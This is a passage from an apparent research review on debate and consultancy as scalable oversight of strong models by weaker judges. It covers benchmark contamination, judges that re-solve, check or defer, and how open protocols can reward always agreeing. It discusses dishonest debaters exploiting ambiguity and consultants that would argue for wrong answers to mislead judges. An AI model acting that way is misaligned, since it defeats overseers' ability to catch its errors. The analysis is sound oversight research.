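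Knowing the text of a problem is also different from knowing its answer. Zawalski and colleagues found that several models scored high on the problem statements in MATH-500, but all models scored fairly low on the solutions. A judge that has memorised only the question still has to work out the answer or listen to the debate.

These studies tested models that solve problems, and none measured contamination in the judge of an oversight experiment. Their scores can't simply be used for *c* in the formula, because *c* is the share of answers that a judge remembers. The closest evidence comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), whose researchers trained a model to grade the steps of MATH solutions. They removed MATH problems from part of the training data by matching text, but warned that paraphrases could have slipped through. The grader's results were similar on problems that could not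 have been in its training data. This is reassuring about trained graders, but the study didn't test an untrained judge that hears two sides.

### Whether the ranking of protocols survives

If contamination inflates every protocol's score equally, the best protocol should still come first. Equal inflation might seem likely because every protocol uses the same judge and the same problems.

This holds in the first calculation, where the judge keeps every remembered answer. Each protocol scores 40 points for memory plus 60% of its accuracy on the other problems, so the differences between protocols shrink but their order stays the same.

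Memorization can reverse the ranking of protocols because they differ in how often they challenge a remembered answer. Direct question answering never does. In an assigned debate, someone always argues against the right answer. In open consultancy, a competent consultant does so only by mistake. Suppose the judge remembers the answers to 40% of the problems. If open consultancy raises the judge's accuracy on the rest from 70% to 76% and loses none of the remembered answers, the total is 40 + 0.60 × 76, or about 86%. If debate raises accuracy on the rest to 80% but loses a fifth of the remembered answers, the total is 32 + 0.60 × 80, or 80%. Debate then scores about 6 points lower, although it is the better protocol for real oversight.

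Contamination has misled a real comparison, though the comparison was between training methods. Other researchers had reported that Qwen models improve at mathematics even when training rewards them at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500. Random rewards noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and so did rewards for agreeing with a common wrong answer. The same rewards did little for a Llama model, or made it worse.

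The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, by combining random numbers and operations into long expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. Testing every method on the same contaminated model and benchmark had not prevented random rewards from looking useful.

Contamination may not be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official conversation format and 72.2% without it. The researchers acknowledge that much of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to cope with the format. Long arithmetic also differs from competition problems in ways other than novelty. Even so, an experiment that trains debaters on MATH should include a run with random rewards, to check that the judge's verdicts cause the improvement.

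Researchers can't repair a ranking of protocols by correcting the scores afterwards. Xu and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by a factor that reflects its contamination, which lowers the small Qwen model's score from 15.6% to 12.3%. If the same factor were applied to one judge under several protocols, it would lower every score in proportion and leave any false ranking unchanged. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem with methods that suppress memorised answers. If a method makes a model too weak on half the questions and leaves it too strong on the other half, the average can look perfect even though the model's performance is wrong on every question.

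Their work does suggest a way to find individual contaminated questions. When they sampled many answers from a contaminated model, nearly all its answers to leaked questions followed its most likely answer, while its answers to other questions varied. An experimenter could use this to set aside suspect problems and calculate the gain from debate on the rest. However, a model may also answer consistently because a problem is easy for it, so removing the suspect problems could make the test harder as well as less contaminated.

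### Problems the judge has not seen

Newly written problems are the cleanest remedy, but they are expensive and don't stay new. Zhang and colleagues kept only 57% of the problems written for GSM1k. They withheld the benchmark from the public but committed to releasing it by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it. Testing a closed model also means sending the problems to the company that runs it.

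Altering existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. If the teacher buys five packs of pencils instead of three, the right answer becomes 45, and the old mistake of taking a quarter of one pack gives 57. Remembering the original answer, 27, no longer helps a judge. A program can produce as many of these variants as needed and use each only once. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that such variants cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A judge may also remember the method despite the new numbers.

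In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov and colleagues kept the GSM8K stories but gave the four arithmetic operations new meanings, which the prompt explained. They trained Qwen3-4B to write its calculation in a form that a program could run, and then to state an answer. When run under the new rules, the calculations gave the right result 44.3% of the time, but the model's stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. The stated answers matched the original GSM8K answers 42.0% of the time.

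A model could give the original answer because it remembers it, or because it ignores the strange rules and solves the story with ordinary arithmetic. The researchers take the result as a sign of memory, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) reports the same habit. Its program takes calculations from GSM8K and changes the rules, for example by making the plus sign mean multiplication. Models often used standard arithmetic anyway. Qwen2.5 72B was right 81.7% of the time when the prompt stated the new rule, but only 51.3% of the time when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples.

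Problems that change the rules of arithmetic block memorised answers, but they also test how well a model follows unfamiliar instructions. One side in a debate could win by reminding the judge that plus means multiply. The judge's accuracy would rise, but the experiment would show little about whether debate helps with hard reasoning. Changing the numbers in a problem is therefore a better way to test judges than changing the rules.

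Recent competitions offer problems that are both new and hard. The problems only need to have appeared after the judge's training cutoff, even if the strong model has seen them. Since the judge is supposed to be the weaker model, an experimenter can choose an older one. The cutoff does make a difference, because Zawalski and colleagues found that typical CoDeC scores were 5 to 15 points lower for competition years after a model's cutoff than for years before it.

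New competitions supply few problems, though. The 2025 set from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error on that set is about ±14 points, far too wide to detect the gains in the 2024 and 2025 debate experiments. Researchers would have to pool several competitions, and find new ones whenever they move to a newer judge.

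An experimenter could directly test how memorization affects the protocols by running the same judge and debaters on GSM8K and on a matched set the judge has not seen, such as GSM1k. If debate helps more on the unseen problems, the judge's memory of GSM8K was hiding part of debate's benefit. This would double the number of model calls, but no test of the judge's memory alone can measure that effect.

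## Judges that solve the problem instead of weighing the arguments

A judge that has never seen a problem may still be able to solve it. In an experiment with a reasoning gap, the judge sees the whole problem, so it can work out the answer and ignore the debate. Its accuracy then depends mostly on its mathematical ability. The experimenter learns little about how well the judge would do on problems it can't solve, which are the ones that need oversight.

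### Three ways to reach a verdict

Take the debate on the pencil problem again, with Alice defending 27 and Bob defending 33.

A judge that *re-solves* the problem calculates 36 − 9 and sides with whoever said 27. A judge that *checks* tests a claim from the arguments. It could reread the problem, see that the teacher gave away a quarter of the pencils rather than of one pack, and rule for Alice without doing any arithmetic. A judge that *defers* accepts a verdict from the strong model or critic without testing anything. In open consultancy, it agrees with the consultant, but in an assigned debate it can't agree with both sides, so it may side with the debater that sounds more confident.

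The case for debate depends on judges being able to check a solution. Checking takes about as much effort as re-solving on a short problem, but less on a long one. If the debaters disagree about one step of a forty-step solution, a judge that checks has to examine only that step, while a judge that re-solves has to do all forty.

A judge can also defer to an argument while appearing to check it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) give an example from a training run without a critic. During the day, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first, which gives 128 orders. The judge went through her steps, agreed with each one and accepted the answer, without considering that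 letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive later in the afternoon. The correct count, which includes these cases, is 704.

Elasky and colleagues use the term "frame inheritance" for a judge's habit of accepting the way the solver set up the problem and checking only what follows from it.

The usual definitions of a verifier don't distinguish between re-solving the problem, checking the solution and deferring. For example, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that grade solutions, defines a verifier as a model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns yes or no.

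### Two judges with the same score

Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge solved the problem or weighed the arguments either. For example, two judges might hear debates on the same 200 problems. Each judge can solve 160 of them alone, and each rules correctly on 168 after the debates.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 160 problems it solves alone | 158 | 140 |
| Correct on the 40 problems it gets wrong alone | 10 | 28 |
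| Total | 168 | 168 |

Both judges' accuracy rose from 80% to 84% with debate, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the debates caused the gain. The first judge rarely changed its answer, and on the 40 problems it couldn't solve, it did worse than a coin toss between the two options. Its net gain of 8 correct verdicts, 10 won and 2 lost, could have come from working more carefully the second time. The second judge learned a lot from the debates on problems it couldn't solve, but the wrong side also talked it out of 20 right answers.

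To measure this difference, the experimenter has to split the judge's accuracy by whether its solo answer was right. If *a* is the judge's accuracy alone, *k* is the share of right answers that it keeps after the debate, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the debate fixes, then

accuracy after debate = a × k + (1 − a) × f

For the first judge, *k* is about 99% and *f* is 25%. For the second, *k* is 87.5% and *f* is 70%. Both give 84% when *a* is 80%.

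On harder problems the two judges come apart. If each could solve only 30% of the problems alone, and *k* and *f* stayed the same, the first judge would score 47% and the second 75%. On easier problems, where each could solve 90% alone, the first would come out ahead, with 91% against 86%. An experimenter who picked a judge or a protocol on easy problems would therefore pick the wrong one for oversight. (In practice *f* would probably fall as the problems got harder, because the arguments would be harder to follow too.)

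### Measuring what the arguments add

The split requires the judge's solo answer to every problem, which most experiments already collect as a baseline. Carro and colleagues asked the judge for an answer before and after the same debate, but a separate solo run is safer because a judge that has just given an answer may tend to keep it.

The solo run must also give the judge the same chance to write out its reasoning as the debate does. Otherwise, corrections the judge made by writing out the arithmetic will be wrongly attributed to the debate.

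Lucky guesses are a bigger problem. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 120 of 200 two-option problems and guesses on the other 80. It will get about 160 right. If it answers again without hearing any arguments, it will correct about 20 of its 40 wrong answers and get about 20 of its 40 lucky guesses wrong. That looks like an *f* of 50% and a *k* of 87.5%. A debate that corrects 28 of the 40 wrong answers is much less impressive by comparison. Experimenters can account for this by having the judge answer alone twice and comparing the share of errors corrected by the debate with the share corrected by the second attempt.

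The split also means that experiments need more problems. With only 40 problems that the judge gets wrong, an *f* of 70% has a margin of error of about ±14 points. Reducing the margin to ±5 points requires about 320 such problems, or 1,600 problems in total if the judge is right 80% of the time.

One more comparison is necessary in open protocols, because the second judge might be deferring. If the strong model is right on 140 of the 160 problems and on 28 of the 40, a judge that agrees with everything gets exactly the second judge's results. To rule this out, the experimenter also has to split the problems by whether the strong model was right. In a two-option test this gives four groups:

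| | Strong model right | Strong model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right alone | every approach succeeds | re-solving and good checking succeed, deference fails |
| Judge wrong alone | deference and good checking succeed, re-solving fails | only good checking succeeds |

The bottom right group is the one that matters most for oversight, and it is usually the smallest.

When the strong model writes its own solution instead of picking from two options, the judge makes different errors. A judge that re-solves the problem and gets the wrong answer will usually still reject a wrong solution, because two wrong answers seldom match, so it errs mainly by rejecting right solutions. A judge that defers to the strong model errs mainly by accepting wrong ones.

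### Judges that reason in writing

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict made them worse or had no clear effect. This surprised the researchers, since written reasoning normally helps models solve problems. They guess that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning then disregards the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own.

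Writing out their reasoning may encourage judges to solve the problem again instead of weighing the arguments. If so, splitting the results by whether a judge's initial answer was right should show that judges who write keep more of their right answers and that the debate corrects fewer of their wrong ones.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the models of the time may have been poor at reasoning about other people's work. Kenton and colleagues mention another 2024 study in which written reasoning made language models worse at evaluating text. That study didn't involve debates, so the models had no debaters' arguments to ignore. The result may not hold for newer judges. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* has its verifiers reason in writing because of a 2025 finding that this is more stable than a multiple-choice format, although that finding doesn't show that it is more accurate.

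In the 12 failed debates on logic puzzles from the same experiments, the judge often reasoned its way to the wrong verdict even though the losing debater had named the flaw. These errors are consistent with a judge that trusts its own derivation over a correct objection, but also with one that tries to check the objection and makes a mistake.

The researchers read another 12 failed debates, on questions that invite common misconceptions, and found only one logical error by the judge. In six cases the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater used a reading that suited its answer. Two failures came from weak arguments by the honest debater, two from the judge letting the dishonest debater steer it to part of the question, and one from a lack of outside information. So the judge made logical errors mainly on tasks that it could try to solve by logic.

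This is weak evidence that judges solve the problem themselves. The researchers read only debates that ended in a wrong verdict, so they could not see how often the judge solved a puzzle itself and got it right. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so its own derivation was about as good as theirs.

### Five pairs of models

The best evidence on how judges reach their verdicts comes from programming problems and grid puzzles. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same company acted as judge. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests or matched the correct grid.

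In debate, the critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and then the proposer and the critic gave two rounds of speeches. In open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution alone. Two short versions had no speeches. In one, the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening statement, and in the other, only the solution.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also had Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, read samples of the judges' reasoning and mark whether each judge had done any work of its own. The last column shows how often judges had done so when their verdicts were correct.

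| Strong model / judge | Task | Solved alone: strong model / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own work: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
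| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programming | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges nearly always did some of their own work on the problem. In the other two, they did less of this once a critic joined, and often just summarised what the two sides had said.

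Two transcripts illustrate the difference. One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that are too small for any such tree. A judge that saw only the solution ran through the examples in the problem and approved it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the same judge worked it out for itself, made up a test with three nodes and a total of three, and found that the smallest possible total for three nodes is five. Debate is supposed to lead to this kind of checking, in which the critic tells the judge where to look.

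In the other transcript, the critic correctly objected that a program fails when the input is zero. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program handled zero correctly, but it based that result on a line of code that was not in the program. It ruled for the proposer with 99% confidence.

The high rates of independent work don't show that judges were checking arguments, because the researchers' category also includes solving the problem independently and comparing answers. No person had checked Opus's labels, and each rate on the programming problems has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The fall from 82% to 31% is far too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences are weak evidence of a real change.

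The puzzle results allow a rough test of whether the judge was re-solving the problems. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 15 of the 120 puzzles alone, while the proposer solved 75. If the judge had accepted only solutions that matched its own answer, it could have accepted at most 15 correct ones. In the debates it accepted all 75 and rejected 35 of the 45 wrong ones. At least 60 of its correct verdicts must therefore have come from something other than re-solving.

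Deference to the critic is harder to rule out. The critic in those debates assessed 109 of the 120 solutions correctly and the judge assessed 110 correctly, so a judge that copied the critic would have scored almost the same. In all three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. Adding rebuttals to the critic's opening statement changed few verdicts, so most of what the judge used was already in the critic's first message.

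The types of error on the puzzles also suggest that judges switched between approaches. Here are the errors as shares of all verdicts:

| Judge | What the judge saw | Rejected a right solution | Accepted a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | solution only | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | consultancy | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | debate | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | solution only | 21.0% | 16.0% |
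| Opus 4.5 | consultancy | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | debate | 0.8% | 18.5% |

Judges that saw only the solution often derived a slightly wrong rule and therefore rejected a correct grid, which is the typical error of re-solving. When the proposer explained its solution, judges made almost none of these errors but accepted more wrong solutions, which is consistent with deferring to the proposer. Adding a critic reduced the wrong acceptances without bringing back the wrong rejections.

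Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the study can't show which one matters more. The researchers treat the rule as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs.

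The gpt-oss pair is also a real case in which a judge's behaviour changed but its accuracy hardly did. The judge did its own work in 82% of correct verdicts without a critic and 31% with one, while its error rate fell only from 18.1% to 16.9%. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so relying on it made little difference to accuracy. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the critic had no effect on the judge.

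In a further test, the researchers kept the transcripts of the larger Qwen pair but had Qwen3.5-122B judge them instead of Qwen3.5-35B. The score for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score for debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find for itself most of what the critic had told the weaker one.

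### The same judges on mathematics

The May paper had no results on mathematics. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update, added 721 to 745 competition problems for each of three pairs. The scores are again macro-F1, a choice that one commenter disputed.

| Strong model / judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
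| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Only the stronger Qwen pair clearly gained from a critic. A judge that saw only the solution did as well as debate in the gpt-oss pair and 5 points better than debate in the weaker Qwen pair. Debate looks better than consultancy in every row, and Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes and the third as a failure.

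In the other two pairs, debate beats consultancy because consultancy does poorly. When the researchers read transcripts from their less capable models, they found that consultancy led judges to agree with wrong solutions much more often. The proposer's extra speeches did harm, and adding a critic undid some or all of it.

Judging from the solution alone differs from direct question answering because a written solution to a mathematics problem is already an argument, with steps that the judge can check one at a time. But the judge could also ignore the steps, solve the problem itself and compare answers. The scores are compatible with both methods, and distinguishing them would require the judge's answers when it hasn't seen a solution. The researchers' prompts may have encouraged re-solving, since they included advice to try solving the problem independently before using the proposer's answer.

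The update also contains evidence of deference. It reports the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labels correctly, when the critic is right and when the critic is wrong:

| Strong model / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Elasky and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that judges, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves, are likely "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. A judge that copied the critic every time would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, but these judges were right about half the time when the critic was wrong. The gap between the columns also overstates the critic's influence, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would have struggled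 anyway. Comparing each verdict with the judge's verdict on the same solution without a critic would mostly correct for this.

### Why a final answer pushes judges to re-solve

Kenton and colleagues (2026) argue that grading by final answers can force a judge to re-solve even if it would rather check. Their own judge rules only on Alice's final answer. The argument goes as follows:

1. The judge finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning, or Bob points one out.
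2. Flawed reasoning can still end in the right answer, so the flaw doesn't settle the verdict.
3. The judge can't rely on Alice's answer, because it has just seen her make a mistake.
4. It may therefore have to derive the correct answer itself and compare.

If the judge has to solve the whole problem anyway, debate loses much of its theoretical advantage.

The scoring favours re-solving, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge has found real flaws in 100 solutions, 20 of which still reach the right answer. If it rejects all 100, it is scored correct 80 times. Now suppose it also tries to solve each problem, succeeds half the time, and accepts a solution only if the answers match. It will correctly accept 10 of the 20 solutions with right answers and still reject nearly all of the 80 with wrong ones, for a total of about 90, even though it is a mediocre solver.

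One transcript from the study shows a judge caught between solving the problem and weighing the arguments. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios, given that the two sums add up to 8. Alice found a lower limit for one sum, assumed the sum could reach it, and got about 15.86. Bob objected, in fewer than 100 words, that the sum can't reach that limit because the underlying equation would then have one real root instead of the three it needs.

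The judge confirmed the objection. It then tried one substitution after another to find the true minimum, and after a long search gave up. It had found the case that produces the minimum, 22√11 − 57 (about 15.97), but dropped it because it covered only cases where two of the variables are equal. In the end, the judge ruled against Alice because her solution contained a wrong step.

The verdict was right, but the stated reason doesn't follow from the rule about final answers. Under that rule, a correct final answer should win even if it was a lucky guess after the same wrong step. The judge's prompt may have contributed to the confusion. Under the prompt, Alice wins if her final answer is correct, but the judge is also supposed to decide solely on the correctness of her original solution.

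The argument doesn't apply to every flaw. In the example, if the sum can't reach Alice's limit, the product can't get as low as her answer, so the judge could have rejected her answer without finding the true minimum. The judge has to re-solve the problem only when a flaw leaves open whether the answer is right, as a gap in a proof or an unjustified shortcut often does.

Other results also fit the idea that judges in this study relied on their own answers. The judge model can solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. When the researchers trained a critic with access to the correct labels, the critic soon showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may hold too firmly to its first assessment, although a noisy training signal could also explain the slow progress. When they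 weakened the judge so that it was unlikely to solve problems alone, extra rounds of debate became more useful.

### When solving the problem again is a good check

A judge that solves the problem itself spoils an experiment on debate, but re-solving can be a good way to supervise a model. A judge with its own answer is harder to mislead with a persuasive argument, and agreement between two independent attempts is strong evidence that the answer is correct.

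Suppose the strong model is right on 90% of problems and the judge on 70%, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in 100. The strong model and the judge will agree on about 63% of the problems, and on those the shared answer is almost certain to be right. On the other 37%, the strong model has a 73% chance of being right. Only the problems on which they disagree need further checking.

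This depends heavily on the judge and the strong model making independent errors. Taking a quarter of one pack is a natural mistake in the pencil problem, and two models with similar training may both make it. If the judge repeats half of the strong model's mistakes and still solves 70% of the problems the strong model solves, their agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to only about 93%. In all the pairs Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and the strong model came from the same company. A judge from another company might be a better independent check, though it would probably share the most natural mistakes.

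Telling a judge to work through the problem itself can also backfire. The main prompt for the programming problems required the judge to trace an example through the program independently and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because of a nonexistent bug, which the preceding line of the program prevented.

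When the researchers removed these instructions, the same judge's score rose from 0.661 to 0.746 when it saw only the solution and from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. The instructions had therefore exaggerated debate's advantage by lowering the judge's scores in the alternatives. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse without them in all four set-ups, partly because it produced more verdicts in an unreadable format. An experimenter can't assume the same instruction will make every judge more careful.

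The larger limitation is that solving the problem helps the judge less as the problems get harder. If the strong model is still right 90% of the time but the judge can solve only 5% of the problems, they agree on fewer than 5% of them. On the rest, the strong model is still about 90% likely to be right, as it was before the judge did any work. The judge no longer learns anything from a disagreement, because it nearly always means the judge has made a mistake.

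Re-solving may become too slow long before that point. A person who needs a week to redo an analysis can't do so for every answer that a model produces in a minute. A sensible compromise is to re-solve problems when that is quick, and to hold a debate only when the judge and the strong model disagree. As the problems get harder, the two come to disagree on nearly all of them, so an experiment on debate should report the judge's accuracy separately for the problems where they disagree.

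## Open protocols when the strong model is almost always right

In an open protocol, the strong model defends the answer it would give anyway. If that answer is right on 97% of the problems, a judge who always agrees with the model is also right on 97%. A judge who never checks the answer can therefore have higher accuracy than one who catches errors.

### Why researchers let the strong model choose

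Open protocols are closer to how people use AI, since users don't assign the model an answer at random. Roger points out in *Open consultancy* that ordinary RLHF works much like an open protocol, because the model picks its own output.

Roger hopes that training will lead even an untrusted model to pick true answers, but this depends on the right answer having the more convincing case. If the wrong answer has the better case, and the model knows it, the model will argue for the wrong answer and mislead the judge every time. Assigned consultancy would do no better than chance on such a question, and Roger replies that anyone who knew this in advance should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

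One commenter on the post objects that these are the questions scalable oversight is about. A non-expert might find an argument that √3 is rational as plausible as one that it is irrational, and would see the difference only when the two sides respond to each other's arguments.

Open consultancy can also beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge's confidence in the answer being argued for averages 60% when that answer is right and 55% when it is wrong, but varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 30 points. If a debate compared two such arguments, the right one would win only about 55% of the time. A consultant that can't predict the variation gets the highest average reward by always arguing for the right answer.

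Letting the model choose which answer to defend has another advantage in mathematics. If an answer depends on a long calculation, an open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result. In an assigned protocol, the model has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and an honest calculation then hurts its case.

These arguments concern a consultant whose training rewards it for convincing the judge. Most experiments instead prompt an existing model, which is usually right because its developers trained it on problems with answer keys. The judge benefits from that training but had no part in it.

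### A judge that always agrees

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the strong model picks an answer and the judge believes it with complete certainty. They argue that with today's fairly truthful models, OpenTrust would beat any real protocol that has a weak judge and a strong model, although it amounts to no oversight.

They also tried the first half of this, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, on a sample of GSM8K problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would therefore give the right answer an average probability of over 90%.

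Training the judge can make the problem worse. Roger warns that a judge trained alongside an open consultant could learn to trust it completely. The consultant would then receive the maximum reward for every answer, so training could no longer improve it. He proposes training the judge on arguments for randomly assigned sides, so that it does not treat the consultant's choice of side as evidence.

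### How accuracy can reverse a ranking

The judge's accuracy in an open protocol has two parts:

accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × d

The letters *a*, *s* and *d* have new meanings in this section. Here *a* is the strong model's accuracy (not the judge's), *s* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *d* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that always agrees with the strong model has an *s* of 100% and a *d* of 0%, so its accuracy is *a*.

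In a hypothetical experiment, the judge in open consultancy accepts 97% of right answers and rejects 15% of wrong ones. In open debate, it accepts 93% of right answers and rejects 45% of wrong ones. The judge catches three times as many errors in debate, but the objections also lead it to reject a few more right answers.

| Strong model's accuracy | Judge who always agrees | Open consultancy | Open debate |
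|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| 88% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 94.5% | 91.6% |

Debate leads by 1.4 points when the strong model is right 84% of the time and trails by 2.9 points when it is right 97% of the time. The two rows differ only in how often the strong model is right, since the judge is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both.

The ranking flips where debate's extra catches equal its extra false alarms. If debate raises *d* by *G* and lowers *s* by *L*, this happens at

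a = G / (G + L)

If *G* is 30 points and *L* is 4, the flip comes when the strong model is right 30/34 of the time, or about 88%. Always agreeing with the strong model beats both protocols once it is right more than about 87% of the time.

(The formula treats *s* and *d* as fixed. A strong model that makes fewer mistakes probably makes them on harder problems, so *d* would tend to fall as *a* rises.)

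### Too few errors to count

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. A strong model that is right 84% of the time would make about 20 errors on that many questions. With the invented values above, the judge would catch 3 of those errors in consultancy and 9 in debate. Because there are only about 20 errors, the margin of error on debate's 45% catch rate is about ±22 points.

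At 97% accuracy, the strong model makes about 4 errors, and the two protocols would differ by roughly one verdict. The sample has a 2% chance of containing no errors. Measuring *d* to within ±10 points takes about 95 errors, which requires about 600 questions at 84% accuracy and 3,200 at 97%.

Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as the strong model improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 1% of problems and the strong model answers all of those correctly. One in 16 of its apparent errors is then a correct answer if its measured accuracy is 84%, but one in three is if its measured accuracy is 97%. A judge that accepts these correct answers is wrongly scored as having been fooled.

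When choosing their tasks, Elasky and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because their models already scored as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. They dropped three others, including the mathematics collection Omni-MATH, because the labels were too unreliable.

Bad labels had distorted earlier work by the same group. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They blamed judges' tendency to endorse plausible arguments when both models were wrong, a tendency that debate transcripts strengthened. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges had accepted 90% of the solutions labeled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. But Elasky and colleagues traced that difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review found problems in 57% of the benchmark's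 1,140 tasks.

### Results split by whether the strong model was right

Kenton and colleagues (2024) built open consultancy from the assigned runs in which the assigned answer matched the strong model's own. For open debate, they kept every assigned debate and used "protagonist" for the debater who defended the strong model's own answer. The strong model's own answers were right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one (the group that includes GSM8K) and 71% of those with images.

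In open consultancy, judges were highly accurate when the consultant was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, they did slightly worse when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong, which is the same trade-off as in the invented example. The paper shows these results only in charts, so readers can't put exact values of *s* and *d* into the formula.

Overall accuracy does not show debate's advantage at catching errors. On questions without a hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in debate and consultancy, while weaker judges were slightly more accurate in consultancy.

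The totals helped expose a mistake. In the first version of the results, weaker judges in open consultancy scored below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the strong model. After a reader pointed this out online, the researchers found that they had selected runs using the weak judge's answers instead of the strong model's. Correcting this raised the weaker judges' accuracy to roughly the strong model's level, which is also the score for always agreeing.

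Pooling tasks gives more errors to analyze. At the reported accuracies, the strong model would have been wrong on about 100 of the 640 questions without a hidden text, but on only about 20 in a typical single task. The pooled result is therefore much more reliable than any result for GSM8K alone.

The strong model's errors also fall on harder questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why judges did worse against a wrong open consultant than against one that had been assigned a wrong answer. Some of the judge's failures may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question rather than the consultant's influence. If a judge working alone is right on only 40% of the questions the strong model gets wrong, a *d* of 15% means that consultancy lowered its accuracy on those questions by 25 points, not 85.

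This makes it hard to compare a judge's results on right and wrong answers within one protocol. It is much less of a problem for comparing open debate with open consultancy, because both are tested on the same difficult questions.

Because the researchers reused old runs, the judge had no indication that the consultant had chosen its own side. A judge told that the consultant was arguing for the strong model's own answer might defer more. In the debates, the judge couldn't just side with the protagonist either, because it saw two models arguing for opposite answers and couldn't tell which was the protagonist.

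The trade-off may come partly from forcing an opponent to attack right answers. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the solution. Their error counts give *s* and *d* for the three pairs of models in which debate helped:

| Strong model / judge | Right solutions accepted: consultancy / debate | Wrong solutions rejected: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 99% / 100% | 51% / 78% |
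| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 96% / 99% | 30% / 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 95% / 95% | 39% / 67% |

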